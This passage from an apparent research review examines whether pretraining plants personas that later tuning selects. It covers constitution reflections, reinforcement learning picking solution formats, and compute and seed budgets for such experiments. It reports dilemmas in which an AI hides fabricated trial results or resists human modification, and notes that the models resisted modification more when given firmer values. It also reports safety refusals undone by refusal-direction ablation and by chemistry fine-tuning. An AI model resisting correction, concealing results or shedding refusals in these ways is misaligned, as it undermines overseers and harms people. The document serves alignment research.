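Minder and colleagues planted one character, but they did it in pretraining. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. They then gave a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the opening of each chosen document and had it write a short first-person reflection based on the constitution, citing relevant articles by number. They added these reflections to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful and half from harmless ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and made up 0.55% of the training text. The model being trained could not use a reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so the web text itself appeared the same in every arm.

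They trained five arms at two sizes, with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

| Arm | What changed |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Filtered | The model did not learn to predict documents marked as harmful |
| Early | Reflections throughout pretraining |
| Late | The same reflections, but only in the last stretch |
| Early and late | Reflections throughout, then all of them again in the last stretch |

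All arms then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 single questions and answers, a tenth of them about safety. The model that had written the reflections also wrote these answers, in the same persona and with the same citation style.

Minder and colleagues tested adherence to the constitution with 678 multiple-choice questions. Each had one option that complied with the constitution and three that broke it in plausible ways. After tuning, the larger early model chose the compliant option 66.7% of the time and the plain model 55.2%. Adding the reflections late made little difference.

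The moral dilemmas were further from the training data. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The larger early model chose the misaligned action 18 percentage points less often than the plain model. The two arms with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest. Minder and colleagues audited the dilemmas' original risk labels and found that only 43% were clearly correct. They kept only those, but the arms ranked in the same order whichever labels they used.

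The early arm's advantage was much larger in the larger models, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Early arm compared with | Test | 1.7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late arm | Dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Late arm | Hardest constitution questions | About 7 | 14 |
| Plain arm | Dilemmas | About 2 | 18 |
| Plain arm | Hardest constitution questions | About 6 | 18 |

If this trend is real, a team that tested only the smaller size would have concluded that the planted persona had almost no effect on the dilemmas. But the trend is based on only two sizes, and the larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of parameters from that of tokens.

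Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. All three arms with reflections resisted them better than the plain and filtered arms did. The early arms led on values, but the late arm matched or beat the early one on jailbreak resistance. This resistance was easy to break. Removing the direction in the network's activity that produces refusals made every arm vulnerable, although the early arms kept their lead on values. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the arm. It also weakened the values, but the early arms stayed ahead.

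The results reversed in one category of dilemma, resisting human attempts to modify the AI, where the plain model was the least misaligned. A possible explanation, which the experimenters didn't test, is that a character with firmer values is less willing to let people change them. If so, tuning also gave the model a trait they presumably didn't want.

### Does the planted persona support selection?

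Minder and colleagues say their findings support the persona selection model. In their view, tuning can choose the assistant's persona but can't give it values that pretraining never taught. Their best evidence is the comparison of the models before and after tuning. At the end of pretraining, the early model chose the compliant option on 52.1% of the constitution questions and the plain model on 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After identical tuning, the gap was 11.5 points. On the dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. Persona selection would produce this pattern, because a planted persona remains one among many until tuning raises its weight. The base models answered in a different format from the tuned ones, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the gaps between arms are.

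The advantage also depended on the tuning data. When Minder and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the answers written in the persona's style with the original ones, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. The assistant marker that the reflections shared with the tuning data had only a small effect. The main cue to the persona was the answers written in its style. They had the same author and constitution as the reflections and also cited articles, which makes them about as strong a cue as an experimenter could supply. Ordinary preference pairs would point to any one character much less clearly.

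Another experiment tested whether the assistant would still cite an article that no tuning example cited. For each of five articles, Minder and colleagues removed every tuning example that cited it, tuned the model on the rest and asked questions that called for that article. On average, the early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while the plain model never cited it.

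This shows that something from pretraining reached the assistant without appearing in the tuning data. However, the comparison with the plain model is weaker evidence than it seems, because that model had never seen the missing article and could not have known its number. A model that had only memorised the constitution might have cited it too. The 21% figure is also hard to reconcile with whole-persona selection. If tuning had selected the whole character, the assistant should have cited the missing articles nearly as often as before, instead of losing four-fifths of those citations. A better test would leave all examples about, say, manipulation out of the tuning data and check whether the assistant still refuses to manipulate people.

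Some of the smaller runs suggest that the character mattered as well as the information. Models trained on third-person reflections or plain summaries of the documents scored close to the plain arm on the constitution questions. But the tuned answers contained first-person reflections, so the third-person text also matched them less closely. At this size, the early arm scored only 37% and the plain arm 26%, while guessing would give 25%.

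Tuning on the persona's answers, rather than the original ones, improved all the larger models on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, including the plain model, which had never read text in the persona's voice. Pretraining on that voice made the same tuning work better, but the claim that tuning cannot install values is too strong. The results cover only one short round of supervised tuning, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues list as an open problem whether the link between persona and assistant would survive reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the related question of whether added documents about AI keep their effect through the tuning of a frontier reasoning model.

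The late arm replaced the normal last 25,000 steps of pretraining with about 73,000 steps that trained the model only on writing reflections. This complicates the comparison with early insertion, because the unusual ending might itself have harmed the model. But the arm with both early and late reflections had the same ending and still did well on the dilemmas, so the ending alone doesn't explain the late arm's failure.

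Each arm had one pretraining run, and the published error bars don't cover differences between runs. When Minder and colleagues first described the 1.7-billion-parameter models in a blog post, a reader pointed out that the difference between early and late insertion was not statistically significant, and that some of the safety tests were so easy that even the plain model passed. The researchers agreed and started looking for better tests. The 19-point gap at the larger size is much harder to dismiss, but a second pair of runs would show how much of it recurs.

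### When reinforcement learning picks a format

The clearest demonstration that tuning can amplify one part of a known mixture comes from mathematics. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and sets of worked problems. Each set had a recognisable format:

- TinyGSM answers with a short Python function that always has the same name.
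- OpenMathInstruct1 also answers with code, but puts it between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 answers in ordinary prose.

The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct final answers. A small model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. Its answers also became less varied, and the number of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly.

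Tuning sometimes favored a format that had been less common. One small model was pretrained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before tuning, it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM format for 28%. The TinyGSM format still became dominant during tuning because its answers were more often correct.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each round of training multiplies a format's odds by the ratio of its success rate to its rival's, and TinyGSM answers are right twice as often. TinyGSM's odds start at 28 to 62, then rise to 56 to 62 after one round, 112 to 62 after two, and about 460 to 1 after ten. The update has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the success rate in place of the probability of an example.

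Reinforcement learning sometimes favored the less accurate format, contrary to that rule. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the untuned model produced about the same mix of formats as before, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Reinforcement learning then shifted the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Overall accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end of training. A second reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, led to the same dominant format as the first for each of the two mixtures, so the reversal was probably not a quirk of one training run.

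Model size also affected which format came to dominate. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on all three sets, shifted to prose, although it had initially used prose least often and been more accurate in the TinyGSM format. Its final accuracy was higher than the small model's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more capable of answering correctly in prose. If so, the format with the most room to improve can overtake the one that starts out ahead.

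This makes it hard to predict the tuned assistant from the base model. Two untuned models wrote nearly the same mixture of formats, but the same tuning moved them in opposite directions. Experimenters using Nora and Ruth therefore couldn't assume that samples from the base model show everything about its prior odds. They would need several planting levels, including some that give similar outputs before tuning. Reinforcement learning might also turn a 90-to-10 split between the two women into 100 to 0, even though the rewards favour neither. A gradual change across the arms would fit the Bayesian arithmetic, while a sudden switch from one character to the other would look more like the result in *Echo Chamber*.

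The method of tuning matters too. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model preserved some prose answers in a small model that otherwise used TinyGSM's format. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which the model generates answers and the original base model is fine-tuned on the correct ones each round. This shifted the model only mildly towards one format. The tuning method might therefore affect whether a planted character takes over or remains a minority.

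### Choosing, improving and combining

*Echo Chamber* tuned its models on one narrow kind of problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used two kinds and found that the model kept both of its strategies. They relabelled the numbers in a small arithmetic system so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. In one kind of problem, the model carried out a series of steps on a given number. In the other, it had to work out the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second, though either strategy can solve both.

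The strategies came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, not from pretraining. A model trained only on forward solutions solved nearly all problems of the first type but only 60–65% of the second. A model trained on both strategies chose between them at random and was about 80% accurate overall, much the same as with a single strategy. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model with both strategies learned to match the strategy to the problem and reached at least 95% on each type in all three runs. The models with one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60% overall.

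When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the problems the forward type, forward solutions became correspondingly common. The model was choosing the right strategy for each problem, but someone who looked only at the totals might have concluded that tuning had amplified a single strategy. The same could happen with characters. Tuning on preference pairs that cover both debugging and grief might produce an assistant that plays Ruth for code and Nora for bereavement, and its average candour score would not match how it behaves as either character.

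Training also improved the strategies, but only when the tuning problems were harder than those the model had already seen. It produced no new strategies. Zhao and colleagues likewise found gains beyond the choice of format. After reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, one of their larger models scored 43.6% on a harder competition-style test, up from 33.4%.

How much tuning can add may depend on the training that precedes it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter model they had pretrained from scratch. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs on early snapshots failed to improve. It also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so it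 made some very rare solutions much more likely. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still improved first-attempt accuracy but reduced the share of problems solved within 32 attempts.

If supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's range of characters in the same way, Ruth could disappear before preference tuning begins, so experimenters should measure the planted habits after each stage. Bansal and colleagues also found that adding 10 billion tokens of relevant mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did. This favours using a limited budget to vary the planted text before making the models bigger.

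Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, studied what happens when a model has all the parts of a solution but rarely or never combines them. Qu taught three small models two operations on a string of digits: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a held-out problem that combined them, even in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning didn't improve two of the models. The third improved from zero to 48%, and Qu later found that before reinforcement learning it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems occasionally. Training the other two on just 100 examples of combined operations was enough for reinforcement learning to improve them. It raised one of these models from 6% to 45% after 100 examples, and from 75% to 99% after 300.

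This result is relevant to the idea that tuning assembles an assistant from fragments. A corpus may contain one speaker who is patient and another who is candid, but reinforcement learning can reward the combination only if the model sometimes produces both traits together. DPO with a fixed set of pairs depends less on this, because the pairs can show a combination that the model would hardly ever write. Experimenters could add a patient flatterer and an impatient truth-teller to the pretraining corpus, tune for patience and candour together, and test whether each method combines them.

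### Is a format like a persona?

A format resembles a persona in some ways, such as having a recognisable set of habits. TinyGSM solutions, for example, copy the question into a note at the top of the function and contain no other comments. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone and rewarded it only for correct answers, it followed these habits more consistently as training went on. It also settled on one style of quotation mark for the note. The reward did not depend on quotation marks, so this small trait became stronger along with accuracy without being directly trained.

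But personas differ from formats in three ways. A format covers one kind of task, while a persona should show the same values whether the subject is arithmetic or a family quarrel. A model also commits to a format in the first few words of its answer and can then hardly mix in another, whereas it can easily combine one speaker's patience with another's vanity. Finally, formats differ in how often they lead to the right answer, so reinforcement learning can select between them directly, while a character trait such as a taste for walking doesn't help with algebra.

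*Echo Chamber* and *Select and Improve* are therefore good evidence that tuning can select among things a model has already learned, and they count against a construction account that covers skills as well as dispositions. They don't favour selection over elicitation, because an account based on skills and formats predicts the same results. Experimenters could connect the two lines of research by giving each mathematical format an author. They would add essays and letters to the pretraining data by a person who writes TinyGSM-style solutions and has firm opinions about gardens and forgiveness, and do the same for someone who solves problems in prose. They would then apply reinforcement learning to arithmetic alone. If the model also came to express the opinions of the author whose format won, tuning would have selected a character as well as a format.

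## Choosing model size, open materials and budget

An outside group can run most of this experiment. Two groups have already run large parts of it on public supercomputers, Minder and colleagues at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and Tice and colleagues on the Isambard machines in Bristol. The text and code are free, so the budget depends mainly on how large a model must be to show a character and how many times each arm must be trained.

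### What is already open

Experimenters who want to delete text need a corpus they can edit and a recipe that works on it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) has released all 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, the corpus used to train its Olmo 3 models. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*. Ai2 announced an update, Olmo 3.1, in December 2025. Minder and colleagues drew their 500 billion tokens from the Dolma 3 mix. A group doing the same should leave out the midtraining data, which contains tuning examples. DataComp-LM, which Tice and colleagues used, is an alternative for studies that don't remove assistant-like text.

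Two other families are less useful for retraining small models. The Swiss AI Initiative documents the data, code and methods behind Apertus, now at version 1.5, but its main models have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its 16 smaller Apertus Mini models demonstrate distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A distilled model can pick up a character from a teacher that was trained on the deleted text, so it can't serve as an arm of the experiment. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from the company Hugging Face, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, far more than is practical for an ablation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used its untrained, pretrained and tuned versions to compare how much information each needs to do a task. Experimenters could practise that measurement on the same versions.

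Pythia, released in 2023, was for years the standard suite of small models. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 published a successor, Olmicro, with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Olmicro comes with its data, training code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Four-fifths of its layers are recurrent layers of a newer type, so a group that adopts the design should check its main result on an ordinary transformer.

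Olmicro has only one model per size, but Pythia has a version with repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Each run has its own random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists an older set, with five runs each of two GPT-2 models of 117 and 345 million parameters. Nobody appears to have released a more modern suite with many seeds. All runs within each set used the same corpus, so comparing them shows how much models differ by chance but not the effect of deleting data from the corpus.

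Some finished arms are also available, so anybody can give them a new round of preference tuning without paying for pretraining. Tice and colleagues released their 6.9-billion-parameter models, filtered corpora and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents. Minder and colleagues released all their models, with checkpoints, data and code.

Minder and colleagues' release also contains an experiment that they set up but abandoned. About a tenth of the planted reflections mention one of five facts about the persona's identity, such as its name or its university. The tuning answers mention three identity facts: the persona is called Cato, its lab is DLAB and the Model Raising Team created it. At least two of the five facts therefore appear only in pretraining, and an outside group could ask the tuned models about those now. A correct answer would show that tuning had connected the assistant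 with the character's biography, though a biography is easier to memorise than a set of values.

### The price of a run

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. So

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

An H100, the Nvidia processor that many laboratories rent, can sustain about 400 trillion useful operations per second in this kind of work, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 1.02 × 10²¹ operations, which would take one H100 about 710 hours.

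The table compares this formula with the hours reported by Minder and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues. The last column gives the cost of six arms with three runs each at $1.75 per hour, the rate Tice and colleagues assumed. It uses the reported hours where they exist.

| Parameters | Tokens | Calculated hours per run | Reported hours per run | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 20 billion | 13 | None | $400 |
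| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 710 | 790 | $25,000 |
| 3 billion | 500 billion | 6,250 | 6,300 | $198,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 15,800 | 20,000 | $630,000 |

The reported 20,000 hours include tuning, but tuning explains little of the gap. By the same formula, the supervised stage adds about 115 hours, and DPO took five hours on six newer processors. Most of the rest is probably overhead and the computation for attention over long documents, which the formula leaves out. A careful group would add a quarter to any calculated figure and expect a larger overrun for the 150-million-parameter runs, because very small models rarely use a large processor fully.

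Training all six arms three times at both 1.7 and 3 billion parameters would take about 128,000 processor-hours and cost $223,000. Time may be a tighter limit than money. On a single machine with eight processors, the 18 runs at 1.7 billion parameters would take about 74 days, and just one run at 3 billion would take 33 days. Minder and colleagues finished a run of that size in 40 hours on 160 processors.

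Labelling a corpus takes comparatively little compute. Minder and colleagues' safety classifier scored 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 hours, so labelling 100 billion tokens for one property should take about 50. Writing new text takes much more. Their 51.4 million reflections took about 13,000 hours to generate, twice as many as pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, a billion tokens of letters from invented speakers would take as much compute as six runs at 1.7 billion parameters. This estimate is probably too high, because the generator had to process part of a web page before writing each 53-token reflection. A group should still estimate the compute needed for writing before it decides how many characters to invent, though it only has to generate the text once for all its runs.

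### How small is too small

With 150 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, a group could train every arm dozens of times, but a model that small may not hold a conversation well enough for anyone to judge its character. If its answers wander off the subject, researchers can't tell whether it lacks the persona or the ability to answer coherently. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out all Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly, even though it studied much simpler skills than playing a character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* had a similar problem with early checkpoints, since its method needs coherent text that shows the trait.

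Training a small model on more text improves it, so parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model is capable enough. Ai2 trained every Olmicro model on at least 423 billion tokens, and the one with 275 million parameters answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Pretraining it takes about a day on one machine with eight B300 processors, so 18 runs would take less than three weeks. But a model that answers multiple-choice questions well may still converse poorly. Minder and colleagues' models had 3 billion parameters and still often hedged or refused when writing freely, so the team had to compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead.

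The best way to check whether a proposed model size is large enough is to train one model of that size on the full corpus, tune it, and ask it to play the characters the experiment is about. If readers can't tell the candid helper's answers from the flattering one's, the model is too small to test for either character.

A model might pass this check and still be too small to show the effect, since the persona that Minder and colleagues planted barely changed their smaller model's responses to moral dilemmas. Ai2 could predict the benchmark score of its largest Olmicro model to within 0.3 points from the four smaller ones, but nobody has shown that character changes as predictably with model size.

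### How many runs each arm needs

Two models trained on the same text with different seeds will not behave identically. Because of the cost, most teams train each arm once and hope that the difference is small. Tice and colleagues also trained each arm once, citing work that found training stable across seeds. One of the papers they cite, *PolyPythias* by van der Wal and colleagues, found training highly consistent overall, with some outlier runs. But it measured language skills and the course of training, and a trait that tuning never touches could vary much more.

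Chance variation between runs depends heavily on what is measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times on the same data. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but accuracy varied widely between seeds. The study would have needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. These figures imply a standard deviation between runs of about 5 points.

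The usual formula for the number of runs per arm, n, is

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between the arms. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. With few runs, the experimenters also have to allow for not knowing σ, which raises the number slightly. If σ is 5 points, the requirements are as follows.

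| True difference between arms | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 6 |
| 5 points | 17 |
| 2 points | 100 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so a smaller model can take more compute in total if its effect is smaller. If σ were 5 points at both sizes, detecting Minder and colleagues' 2-point gap on the dilemmas at 1.7 billion parameters would take about 100 runs per arm, or 79,000 hours. Three runs per arm, or 18,900 hours, would probably detect the 18-point gap at 3 billion parameters.

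Showing that two arms are the same is harder still. In an earlier example, the preregistered prediction was that candour would fall by at least 20 points and helpfulness would change by no more than 2. Three runs per arm could test the prediction about candour. Confirming the one about helpfulness would take more than 100 runs per arm if helpfulness varied by 5 points between runs, or about six if it varied by 1. The experimenters therefore need either a very stable measure of helpfulness or a looser definition of "the same".

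A simpler rule, which needs no estimate of σ, is to check whether every run in one arm beats every run in the other. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two kinds of 0.5-billion-parameter model three times each, and the worst run of one kind beat the best run of the other on all four of its measures. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the arms were the same, complete separation in a chosen direction would happen by chance one time in 20. That just meets the usual 5% threshold, and only if the researchers named the direction beforehand. With five runs per arm, the chance falls to one in 252. *ReScraper* (2026) found complete separation between two ways of cleaning a corpus. The lowest score from five 400-million-parameter models trained on its corpus was 0.148, and the highest from the rival corpus was 0.145.

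Using the same seed in every arm doesn't remove the problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models repeatedly and found a standard deviation of 0.0082 in final loss when both the starting parameters and the data order changed. It was still 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Even a small disturbance can apparently change the outcome of training, and deleting a tenth of the corpus is a large disturbance. Experimenters can simplify repeats by fixing the data order within an arm and changing only the starting parameters, since this still captures nearly all the variation.

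Once a model's answers are precise, asking it more questions doesn't help, because that only measures the same run more carefully. Repeating the tuning does help. Suppose pretraining contributes a standard deviation of 4 points and tuning contributes 3, for a combined 5. Tuning each base model four times and averaging the results lowers the total to about 4.3, which reduces the number of base models needed to detect a 5-point effect from 17 to about 13. This is nearly always worth doing because tuning takes much less compute than pretraining.

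### Why late changes are a poor substitute

Experimenters could save far more by not pretraining each arm from scratch. They could change only the midtraining data, continue training a finished base model, or branch several arms from one checkpoint. By the formula, a whole run takes about 15,800 hours, the midtraining stage that Tice and colleagues used takes about 1,440 per arm, and their extra stage of a billion tokens takes about 29.

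These methods are suitable for adding text but not for removing it. A model branched after 90% of pretraining has already trained on about 90% of the dialogue the experimenters want to delete. In the simple arithmetic of selection, leaving out the rest cuts the character's weight by a tenth, which changes the odds by 0.15 bits, while a thousandfold cut changes them by 10 bits. In a real network, late text may count for more than this, and the model may partly forget early text. But a little tuning might bring back a partly forgotten character, so such a model can't stand in for one that never trained on the character.

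Branching earlier doesn't solve this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found usable directions for traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may form even sooner, because the method can't detect them until the model is fluent. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, but the example in its documentation is from 42 billion tokens, when the model has probably already learned a good deal about characters. In a run of 100 billion tokens, branching at 13 billion would save only 13% of the compute and might still be too late. Some traits form more slowly. The direction for humour had barely appeared by the end of Olmo 3's pretraining, so branching would distort a study of humour less than a study of malice.

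Branches also give a misleading estimate of chance variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) had the budget for only single runs, so it took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished the training three times on different data. The average test score varied by 0.1 points, but the three versions shared nine-tenths of their training, so this is a poor guide to how much three separate runs would differ.

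Branching works well for the restored arm, which starts from a model trained without the missing text. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of that text would take about 70 hours. Experimenters should save the optimiser's state along with the parameters, as Ai2 did for *Olmicro*, so that training resumes smoothly.

### A staged plan

A group should commit its budget in stages. The plan below spends little until the experimenters know that their filters work and how noisy their measurements are.

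| Stage | What to train | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuning only, on models others have released | Probably under 1,000 |
| 2 | Six arms, three runs each, 150 million parameters | 225 |
| 3 | Six arms, three runs each, 1.7 billion parameters | 14,200 |
| 4 | Three arms, three runs each, 3 billion parameters | 56,700 |

In the first stage, the group tunes the ten 410-million-parameter models in *PolyPythias* identically. These models differ only in their seeds, so the spread in their behaviour gives a first estimate of σ. The group can also tune the released arms and ask them about the abandoned identity facts.

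The second stage tests the corpora, not character. Models trained without dialogue should predict held-out dialogue worse than models trained with an equal amount of random text removed. If they don't, the filter has failed, and the group should fix it before continuing.

At 1.7 billion parameters, the experimenters check whether the full-corpus model can play the relevant characters on request and whether the deletion made a model worse at it. If it didn't, training larger models on the same corpora would waste most of the budget. Differences in untrained traits after tuning may appear only in a larger model, so failing to find them at this size is not a reason to stop.

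The fourth stage keeps the three arms that best distinguish between the accounts: the full corpus, the corpus without persona-bearing text, and the corpus with matched text removed to control for lost subject matter. The first four stages together would cost about $126,000, not counting staff, failed runs or newly written characters.

The group should publish its stopping rule before the last stage begins. Suppose it has predicted that removing the persona will lower candour by 20 points. After three runs per arm, it calculates a 97.5% confidence interval for the difference in candour between the persona removal and its matched control. The interval is wider than the usual 95% one because the group may look at the results twice, and each look adds a chance of a false alarm. The group stops if the interval excludes zero, because the removal has then had an effect, or if it excludes a 20-point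 fall, because the prediction has then failed. If σ is 5 points, the interval will extend about 12 points either side of the estimate, which is usually narrow enough to decide.

If the interval includes both values, the group adds two runs per arm. These take another 37,800 hours and $66,000, and would narrow the interval to about 8 points either side. The group stops after five runs per arm whatever the result, and reports the experiment as inconclusive if the interval still includes both values.

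## Giving every model the same preference tuning

Suppose a group pretrains one model on a full corpus and another on a corpus without dialogue, then tunes both on the same 10,000 preference pairs. The first soon answers politely, while the second has barely learned to take turns. Here, "the same tuning" means the same data and the same number of steps. It could also mean tuning each model until it has moved a set distance from its starting point, or until it reaches a set reward. Each definition leads to a different comparison of the two models, so experimenters should decide which comparison they want before they start tuning.

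### The mathematics of preference tuning

Developers who tune by reinforcement learning adjust the language model to raise its average score from a separate reward model. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses that the new model writes, and β sets how much that movement costs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the best possible model under this objective gives response y to prompt x the probability

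new p(y | x) = old p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their contribution was to turn this formula round and remove the reward model. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(new p / old p) + β log Z(x). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, a judge's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the awkward term Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

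loss = −log σ( β log [new p(y⁺ | x) / old p(y⁺ | x)] − β log [new p(y⁻ | x) / old p(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts a difference in reward into the probability of preferring y⁺. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The pairs that the model ranks most wrongly have the most influence.

With β = 0.1, a courteous type of response that starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶ needs a reward advantage of 0.1 × ln(10⁶), or about 1.38, to reach even odds against all other responses, because exp(r/β) has to make up a factor of a million. A type that starts at 10⁻³ needs about 0.69. Making the response a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the advantage it needs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an advantage of 0.69 means the judge prefers the courteous response in two comparisons out of three, and 1.38 means four out of five.

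The formula describes the end point of training and does not include the number of pairs. If the judge always prefers courtesy, the best-fitting reward advantage is infinite, and training keeps shifting the model toward courtesy until the experimenters stop it. The number of training steps then matters as much as β.

### Three ways to be identical

The same example shows how much the result depends on the stopping rule. Before tuning, one in a thousand responses is courteous in the first arm and one in a million in the second. The table shows the percentage of responses that are courteous after tuning, and gives KL distances in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

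| What the experimenters hold equal | First arm | Second arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, β and steps (here, training to the optimum with a reward advantage of 0.69) | 50% | 0.1% | What does one tuning recipe produce from each corpus? |
| Distance moved, at 2.8 nats | 50% | 24% | How far does an equal change take each model? |
| Reward reached | 50%, after 2.8 nats | 50%, after 6.2 nats | Do models that have learned the trained behaviour equally well differ in other ways? |

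A developer deciding whether to filter a corpus needs the comparison in the first row, because they will use the same tuning recipe either way. But it is a poor test of untrained traits, because a second model that lacks candour may just be undertuned. Tuning both models to the same reward removes that explanation, but the second model then moves more than twice as far and may pick up more side effects.

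Matching the distance has its own difficulty, since some of it may come from changes unrelated to character. For example, a model pretrained without dialogue has to learn when to stop writing, which adds to its distance. Further increases in distance also add less reward as training goes on. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites a finding that average reward rises roughly with the square root of KL, so doubling the distance adds only about 40% to the reward.

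Experimenters can control how far tuning moves a model from its starting point with a KL penalty or by stopping at a set KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early, though it can yield a higher reward model score at the same distance. This implies that the two methods produce different models, so every arm should use the same method. Each arm should also measure distance from its own starting model, because a shared reference model would pull every arm towards the corpus that model was trained on.

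A group can avoid doing three sets of runs by tuning every arm on the same data, saving snapshots along the way, and later picking those that match in distance or reward. The main test of character compares the snapshots matched in reward.

### Why reweighting does not confirm selection

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for the best model has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This resembles the selection account, except that the formula is about whole responses and contains no personas.

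Almost any tuned model can be described as a reweighted version of its base model. If both models give every response a nonzero probability, defining the reward as β log(new p / old p) makes the description exact. The formula fits a model that learned to be polite entirely during tuning as well as it fits one that selected a polite character it had learned in pretraining. Showing that tuning reweighted the base model's responses therefore isn't evidence for selection.

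A model can keep much of what it started with even without the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal model trained without it would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. But Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty in their mathematics experiments and got similar performance, presumably because real training stops well short of that ideal.

Personas matter on prompts the tuning data doesn't cover. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if all responses to a question about grief have the same reward, the ideal tuned model answers that question exactly as before. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on preference pairs about cooking can change what it writes about grief. If tuning selects a character, this change should follow one the model learned in pretraining. The formula doesn't predict this, so evidence for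 selection has to come from the effect on unrelated prompts.

### Models that cannot yet hold a conversation

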